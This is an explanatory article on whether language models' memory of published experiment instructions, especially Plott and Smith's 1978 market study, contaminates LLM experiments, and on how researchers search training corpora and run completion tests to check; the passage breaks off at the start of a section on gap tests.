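# Whether published experimental instructions contaminate language-model results: memory of classic studies and how to test for it

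## The Plott–Smith instructions and what a model can remember of an experiment

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text from statistical patterns in a very large body of writing. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, economists and psychologists have given such models the instructions of experiments designed for people and recorded the answers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, call these studies, in which a model replaces the human participant, LLM experiments. Some researchers read the answers as evidence about the model's own preferences and reasoning, while others read them as evidence about whether a model behaves enough like a person to stand in for one.

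Both readings assume that the model responds to the situation described in the prompt. That assumption is doubtful when the situation is famous. Textbooks, journal articles and web pages have reproduced the instructions of classic experiments for decades, and developers train models on such text. A model has been exposed to a study if the study's instructions, design or results were in its training data. Contamination, or leakage, occurs when that exposure makes the model's answers a misleading guide to how it would behave on material that was not in its training data.

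A language model's results are contaminated when its recall of a study changes its behaviour. This is much harder to establish than whether the text was in the training data or whether the model can recall it. A text can be in the training data even if the model cannot reproduce a line of it, and a model that can reproduce the text or name the study may still make the same choices it would have made otherwise.

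A market experiment that Charles Plott and Vernon Smith published in 1978 makes a good test case because its instructions are short and public, and economic theory gives an exact benchmark for its outcome.

### A market in a laboratory

In a laboratory market, about ten people trade a fictitious good. The experimenter privately tells each buyer what a unit is worth to them and each seller what a unit costs to supply. Buyers keep in cash the difference between the value and the price they pay, and sellers keep the difference between the price they receive and the cost. Trading runs in periods of a few minutes, often with the same values and costs each time, so that people can learn from the previous period's prices.

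Smith (1962) used private reservation prices of this kind, adopting an idea from a 1948 paper by Edward Chamberlin. The buyers' limits, ranked from highest to lowest, form a demand curve, and the sellers' costs, ranked from lowest to highest, form a supply curve. Only the experimenter can draw these curves, because each trader sees just one sheet of paper.

Economists call the technique induced value. In a later essay on method, Smith describes how it works for buyers. The experimenter promises each buyer cash receipts R(q) for holding q units, where each extra unit adds something but less than the one before. A buyer who pays a price p per unit earns R(q) − pq, so does best to keep buying as long as the next unit adds at least p to the receipts. This rule gives the quantity each buyer wants at every price. The experimenter can add up these quantities to get market demand without asking anyone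 about their tastes.

The competitive equilibrium price is the price at which the quantity buyers want equals the quantity sellers offer. A small market from *Attainment of Equilibrium* (Collins, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this, leaving out a stage of the experiment in which sellers commit to production in advance. Five buyers want one unit each, which they value at 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 respectively. Five sellers can supply one unit each, at a cost of 4. At a price of 5, every seller wants to sell but only two buyers want to buy. At a price of 3, three buyers want to buy but no seller wants to sell. The two quantities balance at the equilibrium price of 4.

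The buyer with a value of 4 gains nothing by trading at a price of 4, and so may not trade. Collins and colleagues therefore paid human buyers a commission of 0.1 for each purchase, which gives that buyer a small gain from buying. They credit Plott and Smith with the first practical use of such commissions.

Experimenters also want to know how much of the possible gain a market delivers. Vecon Lab's *Posted Offer Market*, the guide to a piece of teaching software, defines efficiency as the traders' total earnings divided by the largest total they could have earned. In the five-buyer market the largest total is 6, which is 8 − 4 plus 6 − 4. If the buyer with a value of 8 misses out and the buyers with values of 6 and 4 get units, the total is 2 and efficiency is one third. The prices they pay don't affect that figure, so a market can do well on price and badly on efficiency, or the reverse.

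### What Plott and Smith compared

*An Experimental Examination of Two Exchange Institutions* appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 1978. Plott and Smith saw the laboratory as a place to test theories of how prices adjust without a central price-setter. If a theory kept failing in a simple laboratory market, they saw little reason to trust it in a more complex one. Earlier experiments had measured how different forms of market organisation affect prices, efficiency and the path of convergence. The variable of interest was the trading rule, meaning how prices reach traders and how contracts close.

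Plott and Smith compared two trading rules. With oral bids, buyers call out prices during the period for everyone to hear, so they can respond to each other's bids, and a seller can accept a bid at any moment. With posted bids, each buyer commits to a price at the start of the period, and sellers then accept or reject it. Each participant knew only their own values or costs, as Collins and colleagues note, and the competitive equilibrium served as the benchmark.

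The benchmark depends only on values and costs, so it is the same under both trading rules. If two groups with the same values and costs end up with different prices or efficiency, the trading rule is the likely cause. Vecon Lab calls the paper seminal for the study of posted prices, and Plott returned to the subject for a wider readership in *Laboratory Experiments in Economics* (1986), an article in *Science*.

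In most later work, sellers post the prices. These posted-offer markets tend to have higher prices and lower efficiency than double auctions, where buyers and sellers both call out prices. By symmetry, posted bids should favour the buyers who post them. Parker (1995), in *Using Laboratory Experiments to Teach Introductory Economics*, warns teachers against opening a term with a posted-offer market, because it converges more slowly and less reliably. There is less evidence on one-sided oral auctions than on double auctions, and the conclusions are more tentative.

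Collins and colleagues trace much of the trouble with posted offers to the order in which buyers shop, a detail that a casual summary would leave out. When buyers with the highest values went first, their markets could reach the competitive outcome. When the order was random, human buyers and sellers could miss it. The summary "posted-price markets converge badly" therefore describes the older literature fairly but is a poor guide to a market where buyers shop in a different order.

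### The instructions themselves

The Plott–Smith instructions have four parts: general instructions, specific instructions for sellers, specific instructions for buyers, and market organisation. Wang and colleagues reprint the first two to illustrate good practice.

The general part introduces an experiment in market decision making in which good decisions may earn a considerable sum in cash. It divides the participants into buyers and sellers for a sequence of trading periods and forbids them to reveal what is on their sheets. The sellers' part explains the sheet's cost columns and how to calculate profit. Sellers begin with 30 cents of capital. In the worked example, a seller who sells two units for 100 dollars each, at a total cost of 190 dollars, makes 10 dollars. The example comes with a warning that its figures are only illustrative and may have nothing to do with the real ones. A separate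 part covers buyers. The trading rule, which Plott and Smith varied, would naturally belong in the part on market organisation.

The good is unnamed, which keeps participants' attention on the payoff sheet. They read only that this is a "one commodity market in which there is no product differentiation". Wang and colleagues explain that if the good were fruit or meat, some people would be influenced by their own liking for it, and the experimenter would lose control of the values.

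However, neutral wording was a precaution against human tastes, and it does not stop a model from recalling the experiment. It may even make recall more likely. Few people outside a laboratory describe a market this way, so the phrasing clearly points to experimental economics.

Memorising the general and sellers' parts of the instructions would not give a model the equilibrium price, because the costs and values are on separate sheets. Neither part mentions a commission, so a model whose training data included the study only in this reprint could reproduce much of what a seller read and still lack that part of the design.

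### How any of this gets into a model

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, developers run enormous quantities of text through the model. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the actual next token a little more probable. The parameters do not store documents as separate files, but if a passage appears many times in the same words, its opening can make the rest overwhelmingly probable. This can produce verbatim memorisation, the ability to reproduce a training text word for word. When the same content appears in many different wordings, the model may learn the content without learning any particular wording.

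Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text. Further training turns it into a chat model that follows requests. In one widespread method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, their judgments train a second model to score answers, and those scores are used to train the first model. Wang and colleagues warn that too much of this training can make a model give the answer the prompt seems to call for instead of reasoning about the task. They compare this to an old problem with human participants, who sometimes guess the purpose of a study and behave accordingly.

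A model's knowledge cut-off is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The cut-off offers no protection against contamination from a 1978 study, since every LLM's cut-off falls decades later. It helps only with studies published after it, and even then not fully, because later rounds of training can add newer text and a model with a search tool can look the study up.

In an LLM experiment, the instructions go into the prompt, much as a human participant would have received them. In one of their own experiments, for example, Wang and colleagues asked four models to divide 100 points between two accounts 25 times, with different exchange rates each time. Each prompt sequence included a worked example, questions to check understanding, and a payment rule under which one round would count. The same prompt can produce different answers because a model draws its answer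 from a probability distribution, so they repeated the whole sequence 100 times per model.

The payment was hypothetical, as it has to be with a language model. Of the twelve published LLM experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, four described an imaginary payment in the prompt, six described none, and two described one for some tasks only. Among people, the lack of real money sometimes matters surprisingly little. Parker reports that students at Reed College who pretended to be earning money usually produced market results comparable to those of paid research. The exception was an experiment in which each student could contribute to a common pot or free ride. Free riders risked their classmates' contempt, and without real money to weigh against that, results often differed substantially from the published ones.

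The gap is wider for a language model. A paid participant who has read about the study still has a reason to look at the sheet, because it determines how much they earn. A model has the numbers in its prompt and whatever its parameters retain from training, but no payment gives it a reason to rely on one over the other. For a related reason, Wang and colleagues doubt that the usual rules for eliciting truthful choices fully apply to a system that samples its output from learned probabilities.

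### Four things a model may have stored

A model can know the Plott–Smith experiment in at least four ways. It may have stored the wording of the instructions, the design (private values, two trading rules and a commission), what the human participants did, or the theory's prediction that price settles where supply meets demand. It could have learned that prediction from any introductory economics text without being trained on Plott and Smith's paper.

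A model can learn an experiment's wording, design and results from different sources, and it can know one without the others. It could learn something about posted prices from Plott's *Science* article without ever having processed the instructions. Parker's manual describes market experiments for teachers in plain words, so a model trained on it could learn how a market session runs without learning the original phrasing. The usual tests also measure different kinds of memory. Asking a model to continue the text tests memory of the wording. Asking which study a prompt describes tests recognition, which depends mainly on the design and on telltale phrases. Asking what the participants did tests recall of the results. A model that fails the first test may pass the other two.

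The four items can also have conflicting effects on behaviour. Suppose a researcher sets up the small market with values of 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 and costs of 4, lets sellers post prices, and has buyers shop in random order. A model playing a seller has the Plott–Smith wording in its prompt.

A model that remembered only the wording would have no number to draw on except perhaps the 100 dollars in the worked example, which would be absurd here. A model that remembered the design might use facts the instructions withhold from participants, for instance that the experimenter has built the sheets so that the curves cross at a definite price. Remembering the theory's prediction would push the model's prices towards 4, whatever the queue. Remembering the human result from Collins and colleagues' random-order sessions would push them towards prices that need not settle at 4. If the model instead remembered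 a result from the double-auction literature, where prices usually converge, its prices would again be pushed towards 4, but because of a result from the wrong experiment.

Human behaviour can match theory on some measures of a market and differ on others. Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts (2020), in *Randomized Double Auctions*, ran double auctions in which supply changed at random every period and anyone could both buy and resell. Prices came close to the equilibrium prediction within each period, and in almost 90 per cent of individual cases traders bought or sold in the direction theory implies. Yet trading volume often exceeded the prediction, because people kept reselling units for little or no gain. Average efficiency started at between 65 and 85 per cent and rose with experience, whereas standard double auctions with fixed roles routinely come close to 100. Traders with the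 most to gain typically earned far less than theory implied. Asking a model about volume or individual earnings in such a market would therefore show whether it was drawing on the theory or the human record, while asking about price would not.

### When recall and reasoning give the same answer

The classic market result is awkward to interpret when models reproduce it, because the human result and the theory's prediction are the same number. In an ordinary double auction with stable values and costs, people's prices converge quickly and reliably to the competitive equilibrium. If a group of models trades on the original sheets and the price settles there too, the models may have worked from their values and costs and adjusted to one another's offers, or they may have stored the published price and steered towards it.

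How far a result should shift belief between reasoning and recall depends on the ratio of its probability if the models reasoned to its probability if they recalled. When both explanations make the equilibrium price nearly certain, that ratio is close to one, so observing the price barely changes how likely each explanation is. Repeating the market a hundred times does not help if every run converges, because each run again has a ratio close to one.

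New value sheets remove only part of the problem. They move the equilibrium, so a remembered price is no longer useful, but a model may also have learned that prices in such markets settle quickly. A trader who expects this will accept the going price sooner and hold out less, so memory would contribute to convergence even though every number was new. Whether this counts as contamination depends on the purpose of the study. A researcher studying how models trade may regard it as ordinary background knowledge, like an economics student's, but it is a serious defect if the aim is to predict how inexperienced people would trade.

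Markets may also converge without traders who remember the study or reason much. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed in 1993, in work that Sherstyuk and colleagues cite, that double auctions converge even when the traders are "zero-intelligence" robots that do not try to maximise profit and obey only a budget constraint. The market's rules account for much of the convergence. So a market of language models reaching the equilibrium price is weak evidence of economic reasoning, even if the experimenter could prove that no model had been trained on the study.

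Individual decisions provide more information than the closing price. A seller's lowest acceptable price should change when that seller's cost changes, and an offer made before any trade has revealed the going rate should reflect the sheet, not a number from the 1978 study.

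## Finding out whether the instructions were in the training data

A model can recall the Plott–Smith instructions only if it was trained on them in some form. The text must have existed in a form that software could collect, and a developer must have collected and kept it. Researchers can check the first condition by tracing the text from one publication to the next. They can check the second directly only for the few models whose developers publish their training data.

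### Where the Plott–Smith text circulates

The journal article is the most obvious source of the instructions, but also the least accessible. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists the full text of *An Experimental Examination of Two Exchange Institutions* as restricted to subscribers. The *Two Exchange Institutions* record at Caltech, where Plott worked, gives public access to the abstract but not the file. Journal articles of that age are usually online as page images, with a text layer added by optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts pictures of letters into characters. A web crawler without a subscription would have collected the abstract, which contains none of the instructions.

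Caltech also issued the study as Working Paper 83. EconPapers still lists a PDF of that version, but the link is dead. The dead link is only weak evidence against exposure, because crawlers have copied the web for many years and their copies can remain after the original page is gone. Caltech has put scans of other papers from the series online, so a scan of this one could well have been public at some point. It may not have included the instructions, since working papers often leave out appendices. In 2001 Edward Elgar reprinted the article in a volume of Plott's collected work. The reprint has 21 pages, the same number as the original, which suggests that the publisher photographed the journal pages instead of resetting the type. If so, the book's text would also have to be extracted from page images.

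Instructions reprinted in a textbook can be partly free to read online even when the book is paywalled. Daniel Friedman and Shyam Sunder's *Experimental Methods* (1994) is a primer for economists, and Cambridge University Press sells access to its chapters. The book's second appendix, published online as *Instructions and procedures* (2012), is 27 pages long and covers double auctions, posted-offer markets, bargaining and several other designs. Wang and colleagues say it reprints the Plott–Smith instructions. The full appendix is paywalled, but the free summary on its web page consists of its opening lines, which include about 150 words of the instructions. The free text ends just after participants are told that they will be only buyers or only sellers.

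So part of the text is on an ordinary web page, in clean characters, and nothing on the page connects it to Plott and Smith. A model trained on that page could learn the wording without learning whose experiment it was. The free extract also mistakenly has the experimenters preparing to "stimulate" a market, where Wang and colleagues print "simulate". This error marks copies that descend from the Cambridge page.

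The cleanest and newest copy is in an appendix that Wang and colleagues posted on the preprint server arXiv in July 2025. It reproduces the general and sellers' parts of the instructions in full as machine-readable text and names Plott and Smith just above them. Wang and colleagues insert comments in square brackets between some of the sentences. A model whose training data were assembled before July 2025 cannot have learned the wording from this copy.

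None of these sources has the buyers' part or the section on market organisation as open, clean text. Those two parts are in the journal, the reprint and perhaps the textbook, which are all closed or scanned. A model's training data may therefore cover the sellers' side of the market much better than the trading rule that Plott and Smith set out to study.

Economists have also reused the wording. By the early 1980s they had adapted it for markets in which trade harms others, keeping the opening almost intact but shortening "for the conduct of this research" to "for this research". *Ausubel auction with drop-out information*, a set of instructions on an Ohio State University web page, opens with the same first sentence, word for word, but describes a quite different auction. EconPort's teaching page *Posted Offer Market Experiment Instructions* shares a run of 21 consecutive words with the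 Plott–Smith text, from "a market in which" to "in a sequence of". Both pages are plain web text that any crawler can collect. *Instructions and procedures* encourages this reuse by inviting readers to simplify the instructions for classroom use or elaborate them for research, and to write to other authors for theirs.

### Archives, software and datasets

Instructions for newer experiments appear in more places than those from a 1978 paper. Many economics journals require authors to deposit data and code, and the deposit often includes the instructions as a PDF or word-processor file, sometimes inside a compressed archive that a simple crawler would not unpack. Trial registries hold instructions as attachments. Instructions in software are more likely to be in training data. In oTree, a widely used open-source system for running experiments in a web browser, the instructions are in page templates,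 as ordinary sentences between layout commands. Researchers often share these templates on public code sites, and developers train models on code. The same files may contain the payoff formulas and the order of the rounds, so a model trained on them could learn the design as well as the wording.

Some datasets of experiments were built specifically to train language models. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain language, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 individual choices. They used this collection, Psych-101, to train a language model to predict what people choose. It covers many canonical studies of decision-making, memory and learning, so a researcher working with a classic gambling or learning task should check it first. Market trading is not listed among its main domains, so it is not an obvious way for Plott and Smith's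 instructions to have entered training data. The training part is available as a single 859-megabyte text file, under a licence that allows almost any use, on the *Psych-101* page of user marcelbinz on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

The format matters as much as the size. *Psych-201*, a planned successor about ten times as large, requires contributors to submit one entry per participant, each beginning with the instructions, in the original paper's words if possible. If Psych-101 follows the same pattern, an average experiment's instructions appear in it about 375 times, once per participant. A developer who added the file to an ordinary training run without removing near-identical entries would repeat those instructions hundreds of times, making verbatim memorisation likely.

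Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B only on the tokens that recorded human responses. The instructions were in the input, but the model was not trained to predict them, so fine-tuning exposed it much more directly to the results of the 160 experiments in Psych-101 than to their wording. They also tested the model on experiments left out of Psych-101, such as a version of a known learning task with magic carpets in place of spaceships. Those experiments could still have been in the data Meta had already used to train Llama.

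### What developers, courts and publishers have disclosed

Wang and colleagues call a model open-sourced when its developer releases the architecture and the weights (the parameters). This lets anyone run the model but doesn't reveal its training data. Of the four models they tested, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B have public weights, and GPT-4o does not. None has a public training corpus, so the search described below could not be run on the training data of any of them.

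Developers describe their training data only briefly. In its documentation for Llama 3.1, Meta reports about 15 trillion tokens from publicly available sources, which is too general to show whether a particular textbook was included. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, although they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The official template asks for the main datasets and the most heavily crawled web domains, but not individual pages. An entry for Cambridge's domain would therefore make exposure to the free extract more likely without confirming it.

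Lawsuits have produced more specific evidence. The record in *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in June 2025, showed that Meta had trained Llama models on books downloaded from shadow libraries, which are large unauthorised collections. One of these, Library Genesis, also holds journal articles. According to the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* the same month, Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and had also bought print books in bulk and scanned them. A paywall around a 1994 textbook is therefore weak evidence that a model was not trained on it.

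These records may not show whether a particular appendix was in the training data. The *Bartz* ruling distinguished the library Anthropic kept from the selections it used for training, so a title in the library need not have been used. The case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement covering roughly half a million works, and researchers can check the list of those works for a title. Finding *Experimental Methods* there would show that Anthropic had downloaded a copy, but its absence would show little because the list includes only works that met conditions such as timely copyright registration.

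Publishers have also sold access. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft worth an initial $10 million, and Wiley reported $23 million from a similar agreement. Oxford University Press, which holds the copyright in the 1978 article, confirmed that year that it was working with companies developing language models, and Cambridge University Press began asking its authors to opt in. The announcements gave sums or partners but did not list the titles covered. A search of web data would also miss journal text obtained under licence, because that text would leave no trace on the open web.

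For a closed model, a researcher can usually establish that exposure was possible, and sometimes that it was likely. Exposure to the opening of the Plott–Smith instructions is likely, because the text is on a major publisher's public web page and its sentences recur in other instructions. For the parts on buyers and market organisation, the evidence supports only possible exposure.

### Searching an open corpus

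A few developers publish their training data, so researchers can search it for the instructions. The best-known current example is Olmo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers can also search older public collections, such as the Pile.

Infini-gram, a search engine released in 2024 by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, makes it practical to search trillions of tokens for an exact phrase. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. This sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. The program finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the range, and their positions in the list give the count. Because it doesn't read through the corpus, an exact count takes a fraction of a second.

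Eight to twelve words is a reasonable length for a search string. A shorter string may turn up by chance, while a longer one is more likely to contain a misread letter, which would prevent an exact match. Even a long string may not be distinctive. The 21 words shared with EconPort are long enough, but finding them would not show whether the source was a teaching page or the original. Researchers can check whether a string is distinctive by first searching for it in texts they know are related to the original.

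| Candidate string | Words | Known to occur in | What a match would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is an experiment in the economics of market decision making" | 11 | *Instructions and procedures*; Wang and colleagues; *Ausubel auction* | Stock opening; poor evidence of this study |
| "will be buyers and some of you will be sellers" | 10 | *Instructions and procedures*; Wang and colleagues; EconPort | Some market experiment |
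| "Two kinds of sheets will now be distributed" | 8 | *Instructions and procedures*; Wang and colleagues | The Plott–Smith text or a close adaptation |
| "In this experiment we are going to stimulate a market" | 10 | *Instructions and procedures* | A copy of the Cambridge extract |
| "useful to a seller in deciding at any time during" | 10 | Wang and colleagues | The sellers' part, which the free extract does not reach |

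Infini-gram matches tokens exactly, so a search string won't match a copy that differs in punctuation or capitalization. For example, a sentence in the sellers' part has a long dash before "there are no inventories", and different copies may have a hyphen, two hyphens or a space instead. Search strings should also avoid the places where Wang and colleagues inserted their comments. A string that runs from "no product differentiation" into the following sentence would not match their copy.

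The researcher then searches for each string, records the exact count and reads the matching documents. The count alone can mislead, because forty matches could be forty websites or one page crawled forty times. The documents show whether the match is the full instructions, the 150-word extract, or an adaptation with a different trading rule. They also show whether the text appears with Plott and Smith's names or the results, which affects whether a model could connect the wording to the study. If the string about sellers appears in data collected before July 2025, it cannot have come from Wang and colleagues, so another copy of the sellers' part must have been available.

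The simplest way to find near matches is to cut the passage into fragments of four or five words and look for documents that contain several of them close together. Infini-gram accepts such combined queries. A page with "sheets will now be" and "function only as a seller" a few lines apart is almost certainly related to the Plott–Smith text, even if searches for longer strings find nothing.

Control strings make the counts interpretable. One set should come from texts of similar age and form outside the study, for instance a distinctive sentence from each of twenty other articles in the 1978 volume of the *Review of Economic Studies*. If fifteen of the twenty turn up, the corpus evidently contains much of that journal, and zero matches for Plott and Smith would be some evidence that their text is absent. If none turn up, zero matches would be expected for any article in the volume and would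 show only that the corpus contains little from old economics journals. A second set should consist of the candidate strings with one word changed, say "three kinds of sheets", and should return almost nothing. If it returns many matches, the phrase is a common pattern and the original count is inflated.

Nobody appears to have published counts for the Plott–Smith strings in any corpus. A study that reports such counts should give the exact strings, the name and version of the index, the counts for the controls, and the date of the search, so that others can repeat it.

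OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute released in 2025, works in the opposite direction, starting from an answer that an Olmo model has just written. It finds long stretches of the answer that also occur word for word in the model's training data and links to the documents that contain them. If an Olmo model, asked to write instructions for a market experiment, produced the line about two kinds of sheets, OLMoTrace could show which training documents contain it. A link proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model got them from that document or that the document affected any decision in the market.

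Either tool provides direct evidence only for models trained on the corpus that was searched. For GPT-4o or Claude, the evidence is indirect. Most developers draw on similar crawls of the public web, so a page found in several open corpora was probably available to other developers too. But each developer filters and removes duplicates in its own way, so the page may not have stayed in the training data.

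### When a search finds nothing

Searches most often miss a text that is in the corpus because it was badly converted. In a scan of Smith's *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962) that circulates online, the article is set in two narrow columns, and four of its first fourteen lines end in the middle of a word, so "growing" comes out as "grow- ing". Lines average about six words, so almost any string of eight words crosses a line break, and many cross a broken word. A footnote also interrupts a sentence. In a scan of an early adaptation of the Plott–Smith instructions, OCR turned a heading into "Speciic irnstructions to buyers" and a cost of $160 into "$Io6".

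If the scanning software misreads one character in a hundred, independently, the chance that it reads a ten-word string of about 60 characters correctly is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55 per cent. With ten strings from different parts of the text, the chance that all of them contain an error is below one in a thousand. The true risk is higher because errors cluster on badly printed pages, but searching for strings from several pages is still much more reliable than searching for one sentence.

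A search can also miss the instructions because it covers only a sample of the corpus. If a text occurs k times and the sample holds 1 per cent of the documents, the chance of missing every copy is 0.99 to the power of k. That is about 90 per cent for ten copies and 37 per cent for a hundred.

Paraphrase is harder to deal with, because no choice of strings can solve it. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how common it is in Olmo 3's training data by looking for semantic duplicates, texts with the same content as a test item in different words. Developers' usual filters for keeping test material out of training miss such texts because they compare short runs of words. For example, one test item asks for a program that flattens a nested list. The corpus contained a program that does this by another method, with different variable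 names, and shares hardly a line with the test item.

Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to search Olmo 3's training data for duplicates of test items. An embedding model converts a passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two lists a and b is their cosine, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The team embedded 1 per cent of the base training data and all of the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test item, they took the most similar passages and had a language model judge whether each was a true duplicate. A stronger model checked the positives, and the team compared the judgments with their own on 190 items.

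Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate among its hundred closest passages, as did 75.9 per cent of the harder programming-contest problems in CodeForces. When only the closest passage was checked, the CodeForces figure fell to 28.4 per cent, so the result depends heavily on how many passages are checked. Spiesberger and colleagues treat 75.9 per cent as a lower bound, because checking all the data would very likely turn up more duplicates. Easier problems were more likely to have duplicates, which fits their suggestion that many duplicates arise when people independently write the same simple thing.

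For MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, the closest passages the method found had a similarity of only about 0.4, and inspection by hand turned up no duplicates. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, exact copies of 70 per cent of the test items were in the data for one of Olmo 3's last training stages, although the developers had applied the standard filters. A researcher who searched only the pretraining corpus would have missed these copies, so a search for experimental instructions should cover the later stages too.

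They then tested whether duplicates change performance by training Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half of a test set and measuring its accuracy on both halves. On MuSR, both kinds of copy raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and the untrained half improved as much as the trained half. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the trained half and 2 on the untrained half, while reworded copies raised it by 9 and 7. On ZebraLogic, reworded copies had almost no effect. Training on passages that were similar but not duplicates barely changed the scores on MuSR or MBPP. The effect of a paraphrase therefore depends a good deal on the task, and the number of duplicates in the corpus is not enough to predict it.

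The figures from these tests cannot be applied to traders' offers, because the tests have correct answers and a market experiment does not, but the search method can still be used. A researcher would embed the instructions, collect the closest passages in an open corpus and sort them by hand, using the categories that Spiesberger and colleagues gave their judging model: exact, equivalent, subset, superset or unrelated. The copy in Wang and colleagues' appendix would be a subset, since it has two of the four parts. EconPort's page is harder to classify. It describes private roles and repeated trading periods in similar words, but its sellers post the prices, whereas in one of Plott and Smith's two markets the buyers did. Whether the page counts as a duplicate depends on what the study measures. It is close enough to matter in a test of whether models understand that they should not sell below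 cost, but in a comparison of trading rules it describes a different experiment.

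## Testing whether a model can reproduce the instructions

Finding the instructions in an open corpus shows that a developer could have trained a model on them, but models retain only a small part of their training data word for word. To test what a model has retained, researchers give it part of a passage and check whether it produces the rest, or measure the probability it assigns to the passage. These tests need no access to the training data, and some also work on closed models such as GPT-4o.

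### What makes a model memorise a passage

Later work followed the method that Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They studied the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, so they could take test passages straight from the training data. They gave each model the opening of a passage and had it choose the most likely token at every step. They counted the passage as extractable if the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly.

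Each tenfold increase in model size raised the extractable share by about 19 percentage points. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the Pile, but the share rose steadily as the number of copies multiplied. Longer prompts also raised the share. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced 33 per cent of the test passages after 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent after 450. These shares are high because the team over-sampled repeated text. They estimated that 1 per cent or more of the Pile as a whole was extractable.

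Some of these completions could have been good guesses. To estimate how many, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent.

Many developers now remove duplicates before training. A model trained on deduplicated text reproduced 1.2 per cent of passages with fewer than 35 copies, compared with 3.6 per cent for a model trained on the raw text. But deduplication made no difference for passages with more than about a hundred copies, probably because the filters miss near-copies. The much-reused opening of the Plott–Smith instructions is the kind of text these filters miss.

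In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters needed about 64 exposures to a text before it reproduced substantial stretches of it, and larger models needed fewer. Today's leading models are far larger, so a few dozen copies may be more than enough for them to reproduce a text.

A model's average memorisation rate is a poor guide to whether it has memorised any one text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from the collection, but almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. It had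 memorised less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel. The researcher therefore has to test the Plott–Smith text itself rather than rely on a developer's published memorisation rate.

### Completion tests

In a completion test, the researcher gives the model the opening of a passage and compares the model's continuation with the original. The match usually has to be at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words, because shorter matches are too often coincidence (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*).

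Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often a model correctly continues text it has not memorised. They gave Olmo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cut-off. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. So about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the single newer passage that matched turned out to have been in the training data.

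The general and sellers' parts of the Plott–Smith instructions come to about 500 words, or about thirteen stretches of 50 tokens. Each stretch after the first can serve as a target, with everything before it as the prompt. This gives about a dozen tests, whereas a novel gives thousands. Long prompts are worth using because Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that longer prompts, up to 800 tokens, extracted more memorised text, though they did not make every passage extractable.

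Some of the twelve targets are weaker evidence than others, because a model could have learned the wording elsewhere. In the same study, Microsoft's Phi 4 reproduced four short passages from a copyrighted book, although its developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. The passages were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned from other sources. Similarly, the Plott–Smith text opens with stock wording that other instructions share, so a model could reproduce it without having seen that text. The passage on the columns of the seller's cost sheet is much better evidence.

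Where a completion stops matching the published text can also indicate which copy the model learned. If a model reproduces the general instructions accurately only up to the end of the free Cambridge extract, it may have learned them from that extract. If it also reproduces the misprint "stimulate", that source becomes very likely.

The prompt must not reveal the text being tested, because a capable chatbot will repeat any sentence on request, whether or not it was in the training data. A detailed summary can also reveal text, though less obviously. Cooper points out that such a summary gives the model the passage's names, events and order, from which it can rebuild short stretches of the original. A request for "instructions in which sellers get starting capital and a worked example of profit on two units" would have this flaw.

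Chat models are also harder to test because, when asked to recite a text, they may refuse, summarise it or write something new in the same style. Cooper notes that they seldom reproduce training data under the standard procedures, but that fine-tuning them on other text can make them output memorised passages. A refusal is therefore not evidence that the model hasn't memorised the text. A completion test works better on the base model, if the developer has released it, as Meta has for Llama 3.1 and Alibaba has for Qwen2.5. With a chat model, researchers should count refusals separately from wrong continuations.

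### Gap tests and the $190 example

In a gap test, the researcher removes a word, name or number from the instructions and asks the model to fill it in. This suits chat models, which answer short questions more readily than they recite text.

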